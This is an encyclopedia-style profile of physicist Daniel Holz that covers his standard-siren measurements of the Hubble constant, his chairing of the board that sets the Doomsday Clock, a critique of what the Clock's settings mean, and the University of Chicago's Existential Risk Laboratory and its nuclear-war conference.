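# Daniel Holz: from gravitational-wave astrophysics to existential-risk leadership

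## Who is Daniel Holz, and what did he do as a physicist?

Daniel E. Holz is a physicist at the University of Chicago who studies black holes, gravitational waves and the expansion of the universe. He also works on existential risk, by which he means threats that could end civilisation as we know it, with outcomes ranging from hundreds of millions of deaths to human extinction. He chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol that represents how close civilisation is to man-made catastrophe as time left before midnight. The Clock belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit and journal that Manhattan Project scientists founded in Chicago in 1945 to warn of nuclear dangers and that later took on other man-made ones. The University of Chicago also lists him as founding director of its Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). In physics he is best known for helping develop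 a way to measure cosmic distances with gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that accelerating masses produce.

### Education and appointments

Holz earned an AB in physics from Princeton University in 1992, then a master's degree (1994) and a doctorate (1998) from the University of Chicago, according to his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2024). His doctoral adviser was Robert Wald, a specialist in general relativity. *Daniel E. Holz*, an entry in the online researcher genealogy Academic Tree, lists his thesis as "Lensing and high-z supernova surveys".

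Holz held postdoctoral posts at the Albert Einstein Institute in Potsdam, Germany (1998–99), the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara (2000–03), and Chicago's Center for Cosmological Physics (2003–04). He then spent seven years at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, first as a Richard Feynman Fellow (2004–07) and then on the staff of the Theoretical Division. During those years he also began writing for Cosmic Variance, a group blog by physicists. *Discover*'s welcome post, *Daniel*, introduced him as an expert on gravitational lensing and gravitational waves.

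Chicago hired him as an assistant professor in 2011 and made him a full professor in 2018. He now holds appointments in the Department of Physics, the Department of Astronomy and Astrophysics, the Enrico Fermi Institute, the Kavli Institute for Cosmological Physics and the undergraduate College. The Enrico Fermi Institute also lists him as a senior member of the Leinweber Institute for Theoretical Physics.

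### Gravitational lensing

Holz's early papers dealt with gravitational lensing, the bending of light by matter, which causes errors in the measured distances to Type Ia supernovae. Astronomers judge how far away these exploding stars are from their apparent brightness. Because matter is spread unevenly through the universe, a supernova looks brighter than it should if its light passes near a clump of matter, and fainter if its light crosses mostly empty space.

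In 1998 Holz and Wald published *A New Method for Determining Cumulative Gravitational Lensing Effects in Inhomogeneous Universes*. Three colleagues had prompted the work by asking whether lensing could explain a result of theirs. The method starts with a smooth expanding universe and gathers the matter along a line of sight into lumps, each in a separate cell. A computer then traces a thin bundle of light rays backwards through one cell after another, passing each lump at a random distance. Repeating this many times gives the probability of any given magnification.

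Other researchers took up the method, and *Lensing effects in an inhomogeneous universe* extended it to several kinds of matter and to more realistic clumps of dark matter. *Gravitational lensing of Type Ia supernovae* pointed out that the method does not handle clustering on scales larger than a cell well and cannot track multiple images of one source.

### How a standard siren works

The Hubble constant is the present expansion rate of the universe, measured in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). A value of 70 means that a galaxy one megaparsec farther away recedes 70 kilometres per second faster. To measure the constant, astronomers need a galaxy's recession velocity and its distance. They get the velocity from the redshift, the stretching of the galaxy's light.

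Distance is harder to measure. Astronomers usually build a "distance ladder", using nearby distances to calibrate pulsating stars called Cepheids, and then Cepheids to calibrate the much brighter Type Ia supernovae. An error in one step carries into every later step.

A standard siren is a merging pair of black holes or neutron stars whose gravitational waves reveal its distance directly. As the two objects orbit, the waves drain energy from the orbit. The pair spirals inward and circles faster, so the frequency of the waves rises. Physicists call this signal a chirp. Its pace depends mainly on one combination of the two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, the chirp mass:

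$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{(m_1 m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}}$$

Two neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each have a chirp mass of about 1.2 solar masses. For a nearby pair, general relativity gives the rate at which the frequency $f$ climbs:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{96}{5}\,\pi^{8/3}\left(\frac{G\mathcal{M}}{c^3}\right)^{5/3} f^{11/3}$$

Here $G$ is Newton's constant and $c$ the speed of light. A detector records both $f$ and its rate of change, which leaves the chirp mass as the only unknown. The chirp mass then fixes how strong the waves are at the source. For a pair whose orbit faces Earth, the amplitude $h$ that arrives from a distance $D$ is:

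$$h = \frac{4\,(G\mathcal{M})^{5/3}(\pi f)^{2/3}}{c^4 D}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second removes the masses altogether:

$$D = \frac{5c}{24\pi^2}\,\frac{1}{f^2\,\tau\,h}$$

The quantity $\tau = f/(df/dt)$ is the timescale on which the frequency changes, in the notation of *Challenges for ΛCDM* (2021), a review of problems for the standard cosmological model. The detector measures everything on the right-hand side except the constants. In an interview with the *Chicago Maroon*, the university's student newspaper, Holz compared the idea to watching someone walk away with a lightbulb: if you know how bright the bulb is, you can work out its distance from how dim it looks.

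The expansion of the universe stretches gravitational waves from distant sources, just as it stretches light. A pair of objects at redshift $z$ therefore gives a signal of the same shape as a nearby pair with masses $(1+z)$ times larger. The formula still gives the luminosity distance, which determines how much the signal weakens, but astronomers cannot get the redshift from the waves alone. The simplest solution is to find the galaxy where the merger happened and measure the redshift of its light. For nearby galaxies, the Hubble constant $H_0$ then follows from $cz = H_0 D$.

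### What Holz and Hughes added

The physicist Bernard Schutz proposed this method in 1986. In 2005 Holz, then at Los Alamos, and Scott Hughes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Using gravitational-wave standard sirens*. They worked out how well the method would perform if a planned space detector called LISA observed pairs of supermassive black holes, which merge after their host galaxies do.

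For each choice of masses, they simulated 10,000 pairs with random positions and orientations. LISA would typically measure the distance to within 1–10%. Most of that error came from uncertainty about the source's position in the sky, because the measured amplitude depends on direction as well as distance. If a telescope also saw a flash of light from the merger, the position would be certain and the distance error would shrink roughly tenfold, to below 1% in many cases. The flash could also identify the host galaxy and so supply the redshift.

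Holz could use his earlier research to study how lensing reduces this precision. Lumps of matter magnify gravitational waves as they do light. If the magnification is $\mu$, an observer infers a distance of $D_L/\sqrt{\mu}$ instead of the true $D_L$, so a 10% magnification makes a source seem about 5% too close. Holz and Hughes found that at redshift 2 these errors nearly cancel on average, but scatter by about 9% from one event to the next. They put the resulting error at 5–10% for each distant merger and saw no way to correct it case by case. Supernova surveys can average the effect away over thousands of explosions, whereas LISA might see only a few suitable mergers.

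So the siren ended up about as precise as a Type Ia supernova. It was useful because its errors have different causes, so agreement between the two would make both more believable. Holz and Hughes acknowledged that nobody knew whether merging supermassive black holes give off any light, which was the method's main weakness.

The term "standard sirens" is in the title of the 2005 paper, and in the acknowledgements Holz and Hughes thanked the physicists Sean Carroll and Sterl Phinney for each suggesting it independently. On its *Daniel Holz* profile page, the university says that he coined the term in 2006, and Holz told the *Maroon* that "we just coined this term". It is fairer to credit Carroll and Phinney with suggesting it, and Holz and Hughes with putting it to use.

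### LIGO and the 2017 merger

Holz joined the collaboration behind LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, in about 2014. Its detectors made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, and the collaboration announced it the following February. More than 1,000 authors contributed, the *Chicago Maroon* reported. Holz led the Chicago team, whose other named members were Ben Farr, Hsin-Yu Chen and Zoheyr Doctor. They helped determine from the detectors' raw output that the waves came from two black holes of about 30 solar masses each, more than a billion light years away.

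Standard sirens became practical on 17 August 2017, when LIGO and its European counterpart, Virgo, detected two merging neutron stars, an event now known as GW170817. A gamma-ray burst followed within two seconds. About eleven hours later, astronomers found a new point of light in the galaxy NGC 4993. Holz and his student Maya Fishbach recalled in the American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (2019) that they were working on the first siren measurement of the Hubble constant less than a day after the detection.

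LIGO, Virgo and several telescope teams published the result as *A gravitational-wave standard siren measurement of the Hubble constant* (2017). Holz was one of a very large number of authors. The calculation runs as follows:

- **Velocity.** The group of galaxies that includes NGC 4993 recedes at 3,327 ± 72 km/s. About 310 km/s of that is local motion, caused by the pull of nearby matter, and has to come off. The team allowed a generous 150 km/s of uncertainty for this correction, which left 3,017 ± 166 km/s due to cosmic expansion.
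- **Distance.** The gravitational waves gave 43.8 megaparsecs, with an error of +2.9/−6.9.
- **Hubble constant.** Dividing 3,017 by 43.8 gives about 69. The full statistical analysis, which takes in the whole range of possible distances and orientations, gave 70.0 +12.0/−8.0 km/s per megaparsec (a 68% credible interval).

The errors are lopsided because of the tilt of the orbit. A distant pair seen face-on produces about the same amplitude as a closer pair seen edge-on, so the data were also consistent with a distance well below 43.8 megaparsecs. A shorter distance means a higher Hubble constant.

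This result uses no part of the distance ladder. General relativity provides the calibration, as Cepheids do for supernovae. To estimate the expansion velocity at NGC 4993, the team used a map of galaxies' local motions rather than the usual method, which relies on other distance indicators.

That independence matters because the established methods disagree, a problem cosmologists call the Hubble tension. The 2017 paper compared its result with 67.74 ± 0.46 from the Planck satellite's observations of radiation left over from the early universe, and 73.24 ± 1.74 from supernovae. The siren value fell between the two and was too imprecise to favour either.

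One way to make the measurement more precise is to work out the tilt of the orbit from other observations. Palmese, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *A standard siren measurement of the Hubble constant using GW170817*, did so with later data on the merger's fading afterglow and got 75.46 +5.34/−5.39, an error of about 7%. But as Holz and Fishbach had pointed out in 2019, the result then depends on astrophysical assumptions as well as on general relativity.

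### Measuring without a host galaxy

Holz and Fishbach expected many more events like GW170817. They estimated that the error on the Hubble constant would shrink as about 15%/√N, where N is the number of neutron-star mergers with a visible counterpart. Fifty such events would reduce it to about 2%. In 2018 Chen, Fishbach and Holz had forecast a 2% measurement within five years.

This has not happened. GW170817 is still the only source whose host galaxy astronomers have firmly identified, as LIGO noted in its summary of the 2026 results. Holz and Fishbach had warned that the forecast depended on how many mergers were detected and how many of them had counterparts.

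When a signal has no counterpart, researchers can consider every galaxy in the region it came from and weigh the possible redshifts. Schutz originally proposed this statistical method, which works but gives imprecise results. When Fishbach, Holz and others treated the host galaxy of GW170817 as unknown, they got a Hubble constant of 76 +48/−23. They also helped obtain a value of 78 +96/−24 from a black-hole merger detected three days earlier, which added little to what they had assumed at the start. In *A gravitational-wave measurement of the Hubble constant following the second observing run* (2019), the collaboration added black-hole mergers to GW170817 and improved the result by only about 4%.

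The alternative that Holz has done most to promote uses no galaxies at all. Ezquiaga and Holz (2022), in *Spectral Sirens*, started from the fact that black holes and neutron stars do not come in every mass equally often. Mergers become much rarer above about 45 solar masses, for example. Redshift makes every mass look larger by a factor of $(1+z)$, so at greater distances the drop appears at a higher mass. The size of the shift gives the redshift:

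$$z = \frac{m_{\text{observed edge}}}{m_{\text{true edge}}} - 1$$

If the drop appears at 45 solar masses in nearby mergers and at 54 in mergers at some larger distance, the more distant mergers are at redshift 0.2. The sirens are called "spectral" because astronomers read a galaxy's redshift from the shifted lines in its spectrum in much the same way.

This method can give the wrong expansion rate if the true masses have changed over cosmic history. Ezquiaga and Holz calculated that if an edge at 5 solar masses moved by just 0.1 solar masses at redshift 1, the inferred expansion rate would be off by about 3%. To address this, they used the whole range of masses, in which they counted at least five features: the two edges of a gap among very heavy black holes, the two edges of a gap between neutron stars and black holes, and the minimum mass of a neutron star. Expansion shifts all five by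 the same factor, which changes in how stars live and die would be unlikely to do.

In simulations, ignoring such changes could bias the estimate of the Hubble constant, and including them in the model removed that bias. The two forecast that a year of data from existing detectors at their planned sensitivity would measure the expansion rate to better than 10% precision. They acknowledged that their model of the masses was deliberately simple.

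Here too, the idea is older than the name, which Ezquiaga and Holz coined. According to *No need to know* (2024), Chernoff and Finn (1993) and Taylor and colleagues (2012) had already shown that the method could work with neutron stars. Holz knew the early work. In a footnote to their 2005 paper, he and Hughes doubted that such population methods would be accurate enough to study dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, unless mergers were far more common than expected.

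By May 2026 LIGO, Virgo and the Japanese detector KAGRA had recorded 390 detections, according to GEO600's *The new LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA catalog sets records in precision gravitational-wave astronomy* (2026). The three collaborations used 236 of them in *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the newest siren measurement, and found a Hubble constant of 71.7 +9.4/−7.5. (LIGO's summary has 71.0 +9.0/−7.1, from the first version of the paper.) The 71.7 figure combines the mass distribution, galaxy catalogues and GW170817. *GWTC-4.0* (2025) gave 75.4 +12.8/−9.1.

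LIGO reports that, for sources without a known host galaxy, the spectral method now provides most of the precision, and adding galaxy catalogues improves the precision by 7.4%. The approach that Holz and Ezquiaga championed has therefore become central to the measurement, although the error is still about 12%, well above the 2% once forecast.

*The Hubble tension* (2026), a review of the past decade's work, cites a tighter combined estimate of 69.9 +4.1/−4.0, from the 2025 catalogue and GW170817, but describes siren errors as still too large to settle the dispute. Holz is also working on another variant of the method. In *The Stochastic Siren* (2025), he, Cousins, Yunes and others proposed measuring the Hubble constant from the combined gravitational-wave background of black-hole mergers.

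### His own papers and honours, and LIGO's

Holz's publication list leaves out LIGO collaboration papers, so it is a fair guide to his own research. Besides the lensing and siren papers, it includes a 2002 paper with John Wheeler on whether black holes could be detected by the sunlight they bend back towards Earth, and a 2012 paper with Saul Perlmutter on the most massive objects in the universe. He also wrote a 2008 paper with seven others on how many clumps of dark matter exist at each mass.

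His citation figures are harder to interpret because they include some papers with very long author lists. His CV lists more than 100,000 citations as of September 2023, excluding only the LIGO papers to which he made no significant contribution.

Holz himself received Chicago's Quantrell Award for undergraduate teaching in 2015, and in 2017 he became a Fellow of the American Physical Society and a Kavli Fellow of the National Academy of Sciences. From 2012 to 2017 he also held a CAREER award (PHY-1151836), a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty. At least one online biography links to a different grant, 0449884. The 2016 Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics and the 2016 Gruber Cosmology Prize went to the LIGO collaboration, and a University of Chicago biography describes him as having received them "as a member of LIGO".

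## How did he come to chair the board that sets the Doomsday Clock?

Holz joined the Bulletin's Science and Security Board in March 2017, a year after LIGO announced its first detection. By December 2022 he was one of two co-chairs, and by April 2024 he was the only chair. The Bulletin began at the university where he works.

### The Bulletin's Chicago roots

Holz describes the Bulletin's founding in Frazier, Holz and Patja's *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* (2024), a Lawfare podcast episode. In 1945 the founders were frightened by the weapons they had helped to develop. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and it had only a few. The founders expected other countries to learn to make them, and they expected hydrogen bombs to follow, which Holz describes as 100 or 1,000 times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They feared the result would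 be a world war. In Holz's view, everything they feared has since happened except a third world war. He regards the Bulletin as, in some sense, the first organisation to focus on existential risk.

The Bulletin also counts Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer among its founders in its latest Clock statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). It created the Clock in 1947, two years after its founding, combining midnight as an image of apocalypse with the countdown to a nuclear explosion.

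The Bulletin still has offices on campus, in the Harris School of Public Policy. But it has no formal connection with the university, as Holz told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in February 2026. His seat on the board is therefore separate from his university post.

The board took its present form in 2008, long after the Clock was created. A vote that year split the Bulletin's single Board of Directors, which dated from 1945, into a Governing Board, which looks after strategy and legal duties, and the Science and Security Board. According to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page, its members set the Clock, advise on what the journal publishes, speak to the press, track man-made existential threats and find new experts. As chair, Holz also sits on the Governing Board.

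### From member to chair

The Bulletin announced Holz's appointment in *Meet our new board members* (2017), along with those of Elizabeth Kolbert, a journalist who writes about climate change, and Jon Wolfsthal, who had spent much of his career on nuclear weapons policy and had worked on arms control in the Obama White House. Holz's entry covered his research, his part in LIGO and his awards, but mentioned no policy work.

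He seems to have joined the board as a scientist rather than a nuclear specialist. Its co-chairs at the time were Lynn Eden and Robert Rosner, a colleague of Holz's at Chicago. Eden said the new members continued the board's combination of expertise in science and policy. Another astrophysicist, Brian Schmidt, who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, joined the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors in the same round of appointments.

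Holz has said more about why he does this work than about how he started. He told Frazier that he does it partly because he feels he has to do something, though he was talking mainly about XLab. He told Shapira that it is tempting to study only black holes, in a period of great discoveries, "and pretend the rest of the world isn't happening", but that he wants a future and so is doing his part. He gave both explanations more than seven years after joining the board, so they may not be his original reasons. He doesn't cite his years at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, as a reason in either interview.

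The exact date he became co-chair is unclear. Rosner was chair in June 2018, when the Bulletin published *Steve Fetter joins the Science and Security Board*. He was still chair in July 2019, when the Bulletin welcomed back Robert Socolow, who had chaired the board for two years until 2013. Holz was co-chair by 1 December 2022, when Spinazze (2022) quoted him and Sharon Squassoni as co-chairs and thanked Rosner and Eden, who had reached the end of their terms.

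The move from co-chair to chair is easier to date. The *Chicago Maroon* described Holz as co-chair when he spoke at an event on 6 February 2024, but did not name the other co-chair. By late April the Bulletin listed him as the only chair and no longer listed Squassoni as a member. Starkey (2024) calls him chair in an announcement of 5 July. Unless the *Maroon*'s description was already out of date, he became sole chair between February and April 2024.

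He still held the post in August 2026, according to a University of Chicago biography online that month. The newest announcements in *What's new at the Bulletin* included changes to both of the organisation's boards but no new chair.

### How the board sets the Clock

Holz told Shapira that the work begins in small groups of experts, each of which writes a white paper on what worries it in its own field. The fields are nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and what the board calls disruptive technologies, which include AI, hypersonic missiles and weapons in space. Misinformation and disinformation also get a good deal of attention. The whole board then meets, and each group presents what has happened over the past year. Holz said the biologists' presentation is regularly the most frightening.

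The board meets at least twice a year and considers whether the risks have become better or worse over the past year, and how the present compares with the whole period since 1945. It uses the first comparison to decide which way to move the Clock, and the second to help decide how close to midnight to set it.

Members then try to agree on a single time for the clock. Holz, who runs these discussions, told Frazier that people are tense and can get very passionate. The board also consults the Board of Sponsors, a separate group that advises the Bulletin and in 2026 included eight Nobel laureates.

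The board doesn't use a formula to turn the white papers into a time. "There's no math involved," Holz told Shapira, although he would like to make the process more formal and has begun work on an equation of his own. The board gives no probability or range of uncertainty with the time. Holz keeps his own view of the risks separate from the time the board agrees on.

### The settings, from minutes to seconds

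The Clock has moved in both directions since 1947. Shapira went through its history with Holz, who called the summary a good one. These are the main settings from the twentieth century:

| Year | Time to midnight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance of the Clock |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs |
| 1963–72 | Up to 12 minutes | The Partial Test Ban Treaty and other arms-control agreements |
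| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and the START treaty |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | Nuclear tests by India and Pakistan |

When Holz joined the board, the Clock stood at two and a half minutes to midnight. In January 2018 the board moved it to two minutes, as close as it had been in 1953. The board cited North Korea's progress with nuclear weapons, reckless talk about using them, misinformation on social media and a lack of evidence-based policy on climate change. In 2020 it moved the Clock to 100 seconds, and has given the time in seconds ever since.

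The board moved the Clock to 90 seconds to midnight in 2023 in response to the war in Ukraine, and left it there in 2024. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, discussed the 2024 decision with Holz at an event that the Chicago Maroon covered. She said every major nuclear state was investing in its arsenal as if the weapons were usable. The board had also noted record investment in renewable energy, but too much money was still going into fossil fuels.

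In 2025 the Clock moved to 89 seconds to midnight, the smallest move in its history. Portside's *It's 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job*, a reprint from the *New York Times*, lists nuclear weapons and climate change among the risks behind the move. A month before the new time was announced, Holz told Frazier that almost all the signs on the nuclear side were discouraging, and that the risk was arguably greater than ever, or at least comparable with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He was more hopeful about some other things, noting that solar power had become cheaper than fossil fuels in many places and that people were at least discussing how to regulate AI.

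On 27 January 2026, the board announced that it had set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight. It cited expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation among the threats that had worsened, according to Lerner (2026). In the nuclear section of its statement, the Bulletin said that 2025 had begun with some encouraging remarks by President Trump about denuclearisation but ended without any reassuring developments. During the year, military operations in three parts of the world carried a risk of nuclear escalation. New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, expired just over a week after the announcement.

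Holz gave Shapira a more general reason for the 2026 setting. He said that countries can reduce any of these dangers only by working together, and that the risks are growing because countries are dismantling the means of cooperating.

### Does the number mean anything?

*The Death of the Doomsday Clock*, a February 2026 post on the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that the Bulletin should drop the Clock. It asks what a change of four seconds means when the starting point is 89, and answers, "I certainly don't know." The post argues that the Clock made a certain kind of sense when it stood for a group of experts' opinion on the probability of nuclear war. The board then added AI, biological threats and climate change, which the post says do not fit into one measure.

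It is easy to see the difficulty by trying to give the number a meaning. Suppose that the time left were inversely proportional to the danger. Moving from 89 seconds to 85 would then mean that the danger had risen by about 4.7%:

$$\frac{89}{85} - 1 \approx 0.047$$

By the same rule, the world would be 12 times as dangerous as in 1991, when the Clock stood at 17 minutes, or 1,020 seconds. The procedure that Holz describes could not produce either figure. He more or less conceded this when Shapira asked him for a probability of doom, replying that he could just say eighty-five seconds, "but that doesn't help".

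Holz generally defends the Clock by saying that it is "not predictive". The board looks at the past, especially the last year, and assesses the current situation. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the Clock has been wrong because midnight never came. Holz believes that civilisation survived the Cold War largely by luck, so its survival does not show that the warnings were mistaken.

But it does not explain the four seconds. An assessment needs a scale, just as a prediction does, before anyone can state how much worse one setting is than another. The procedure can support a judgement about direction. A panel of specialists looked at the past year and agreed that things had got worse. The public can learn that from the 2026 setting, but the choice of 85 seconds over 84 or 80 adds very little.

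Comparisons across decades are harder to defend. Holz told Shapira that the world is now closer to ending itself than at any time in history. The Clock can show this only if the present board uses the same standards as the people who set it to two minutes to midnight in 1953, who considered only nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* raised a similar problem in January 2015, after the board moved the Clock to three minutes. The Clock had last been at three minutes in the mid-1980s, when there were roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons. Holz puts the present total at about 13,000 and agrees that fewer weapons make nuclear war less likely.

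He has reasons to think the danger has grown anyway. Arms control has lapsed, and he considers a race between three powers less stable than one between two, because three countries cannot each match the combined strength of the other two. He also thinks the same danger is worse when people ignore it, because governments are then more likely to blunder into war. These arguments are serious, but the Clock reflects the board's opinion of them and is not separate evidence that they are right.

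The Clock also cannot keep up with a short emergency, because the board sets it once a year. It did not move during the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, although Holz counts the crisis among the moments when nuclear war was most likely. The Clock's closest setting to midnight during the Cold War was in 1953, so Lawyers, Guns & Money is wrong to say that it came closest during the crisis.

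In *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock*, Feltman wondered in 2018 whether the board was taking small steps to avoid reaching one minute to midnight too soon. The Clock used to move by whole minutes, but its four moves since then have been of 20, 10, 1 and 4 seconds. This fits her guess but does not prove it. Because the Clock has a fixed end point, each move towards midnight leaves less room for later warnings.

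Holz has a better reply to the complaint about mixing unlike dangers, which is that the board is concerned with a single outcome, the end of civilisation, and the threats can combine to cause it. He gave Shapira the example of climate change driving people from their homes and causing wars over water and farmland, one of which then turns nuclear. Counting such a war as only a climate threat or only a nuclear one would be arbitrary. If all the threats lead to the same outcome, it makes sense to ask how likely that outcome is from all causes together.

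This justifies having one number in principle, but not the number the board produces, because the members do not estimate the separate risks and then combine them. A single time also hides how different the threats are. A nuclear war could be over within an hour, while climate change does its damage over decades, and a reader who learns that the Clock has moved four seconds cannot tell which has got worse. Holz accepts that the format leaves little room for nuance. The details are in the written statement that comes with each setting.

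Other critics object to the board's politics. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) calls the announcement a political performance that serves a progressive narrative. This suspicion has some basis. In 2024 the Bulletin's executive chair was Jerry Brown, a former Democratic governor of California, and at least two board members had served in the Obama administration, although another was a retired Air Force general. On the other hand, the Clock's most optimistic setting came after a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed a treaty. But the board decides by discussion, without a formula, so outsiders cannot check how much its members' politics affect the result.

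Another question is whether the Clock works as a warning, which is its makers' main aim. Bronson called it an "entrance ramp" to subjects that the public finds hard to approach. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons scholar who joined the board in June 2026, called the original design by the artist Martyl Langsdorf one of the past century's most powerful works of graphic art. Herbert Lin, who returned to the board at the same time, said in the Bulletin's *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* that the Clock announcement reaches millions of people each year.

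The Clock does not inform everyone it reaches, however. 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* (2026) says its writer did not need the reminder, given the state of the news. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, some Bluesky users did not know what the new time meant, and others made fun of it.

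## Why did he found the Existential Risk Laboratory, and what does it do?

Holz says he started XLab because students kept asking him how to make a career of working on the threats that worried them, and he couldn't answer. Most were worried about climate change, many about AI, and some of the better informed about nuclear weapons. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, he called his advice at the time "pretty vague". He could tell a student to pick one topic and suggest a way into it, but he knew of no general route.

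His other reason was the way universities are organised. A student can become a climate expert in a geophysics department, but one who wants to study what climate change will do to economies and governments has no obvious place to go. Holz wanted a community that included philosophers, artists, economists and lawyers as well as scientists.

The Bulletin couldn't fill the gap because it is separate from the university and, as Holz told Shapira, "it's not a research unit". Its job is to warn the public and policymakers, while XLab trains students and helps them do research.

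XLab has no clear founding date, but the most sensible one to give is 2022, when its summer fellowship first ran. Its best-known course began earlier, in 2021, while University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?* still described the laboratory in 2023 as being in the planning stages. The fellowship seems to have started as the Chicago School of Existential Risk, which UChicago EA's *The Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR)* advertised as a 12-week programme on AI and biosecurity. UChicago EA is the university's branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

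The university credits Holz alone with founding XLab. The advertisement suggests that the effective altruists helped start the fellowship, but Holz did not mention any such help to Frazier.

### "Are We Doomed?"

Holz teaches the course with James Evans, a sociologist who directs the university's Knowledge Lab. They had planned it before Covid-19 appeared and had to scramble to add material on the pandemic. The first class met online in spring 2021, with more than 75 students.

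Holz and Evans's winter syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (2024), lists nine Thursday sessions of almost three hours, each with a guest. Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin opened the course with a session on nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who won a Nobel Prize later that year, was the guest for the second week, "Revolt of the Machines". That week's reading included a paper on managing AI risks he wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others. Jerry Brown was the guest for the session on government, and the astronomer Martin Rees was the guest for the last one.

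Each week also had a list of films and novels, from *Dr. Strangelove* to *The Handmaid's Tale*. Not all the reading was gloomy. In the week on uncertainty and apocalypse, students read the introduction to Hannah Ritchie's *Not the End of the World*.

Each class included at least an hour of discussion, according to UChicago News. For the final project in 2021, students had to make "one modest object that belongs to this future world". They produced a recipe for clean water, a portfolio of designs for doomsday bunkers and a version of the children's book *Goodnight Moon* "adapted for doom". In 2024 Audrey Scott, who was studying astrophysics and anthropology, worked with some classmates to make a board game in which players try to get through a series of disasters and become a space-faring civilisation.

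Holz says the main task is to make students aware that such threats exist, rather than to list every way the world could end. He finds it hard to do this without leaving them despondent. Scott said seeing other people take the questions seriously made her feel less alone. When asked whether we are doomed, Holz said his answer depends on the topic.

### The summer fellowship

Fellows spend ten weeks in Chicago doing their own research. More than 100 students from around the world have taken part since 2022, Holz said in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). In 2025 the University of Chicago offered each fellow $7,500 with free housing and meals on campus, or $9,500 without them.

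XLab's staff work with each student to find a question that suits the student's background and interests, rather than assigning a project from a list. They then look for a mentor, usually a faculty member. Applicants do not need a finished proposal, according to *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory's 2023 Summer Research Fellowship*. Past fellows have studied how to deter an Iran capable of making nuclear weapons, how to track pandemics through wastewater, and whether AI agents deceive people.

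The fellowship has narrowed since 2023, when the call for applications covered AI, biosecurity, extreme climate change and nuclear safety. By 2026 it was for work on AI safety, nuclear security or the overlap between them, according to *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*. That is an odd direction for a laboratory whose founder argues that the threats have to be studied together. Holz told Physics Today that when people worry about AI it is generally "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or disinformation. The 2026 programme leaves room for work on AI and nuclear command, but much less for biology or climate.

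### Work during the year

XLab also supports research outside the summer. A working group on nuclear issues is trying to improve models of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Its severity depends on how much soot reaches the atmosphere, so better models could change estimates of how many people would starve.

Another project uses AI tools to map the data centres where companies train and run AI. Holz told Shapira that the resulting database would show what AI development looks like, but that a country could also use it as a target list if it feared that another was about to build superintelligence. The targets could include nuclear reactors, because companies may put small ones beside their data centres.

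A third group of students is repeating published experiments in AI and AI safety to check the results. Holz said that peer review in the field is lacking and that the students have already failed to reproduce several results, which he did not name.

XLab's website has an AI safety primer for beginners. Jo Jiao, an undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy, helped start a student AI safety group under XLab. The group invites speakers and runs research groups and its own fellowship.

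### The Nobel assembly

XLab's most prominent project has been a Chicago conference on nuclear war, which it hosted with the Bulletin, the Outrider Foundation and Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. In 2024 David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, helped start a declaration against nuclear weapons by laureates meeting in Germany, and he wanted to do more. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Life itself*, he planned the conference with Holz and Brian Schmidt, another Nobel-winning physicist. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) credits the idea to Gross and Schmidt, whereas Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025) also credits Holz.

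About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met from 14 to 16 July 2025, finishing on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test. Most of the laureates were not nuclear specialists, which Holz thought was useful because a laureate is not afraid to tell an expert that something makes no sense. The group worked mostly behind closed doors and did reach agreement, though Holz said afterwards that "until the very end, it was unclear" whether it would.

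The text they settled on, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), describes abolition as the only way to remove the risk entirely. It also accepts that fear of nuclear war has helped keep some stability, and it concentrates on smaller steps. The main ones were:

- **Testing.** All states should keep to the moratorium on nuclear test explosions and bring the treaty banning them into force.
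- **Arms control.** The United States and Russia should start negotiating a successor to New START at once and respect its limits in the meantime. China should begin talks about its growing arsenal.
- **Launch decisions.** Nuclear-armed states should keep humans in control, allow more time for decisions and require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. (In the United States the president alone can order a launch.)
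- **Missile defence.** China, Russia and the United States should give up massive investments in it. A country that doubts its missiles would get through has a reason to build more.

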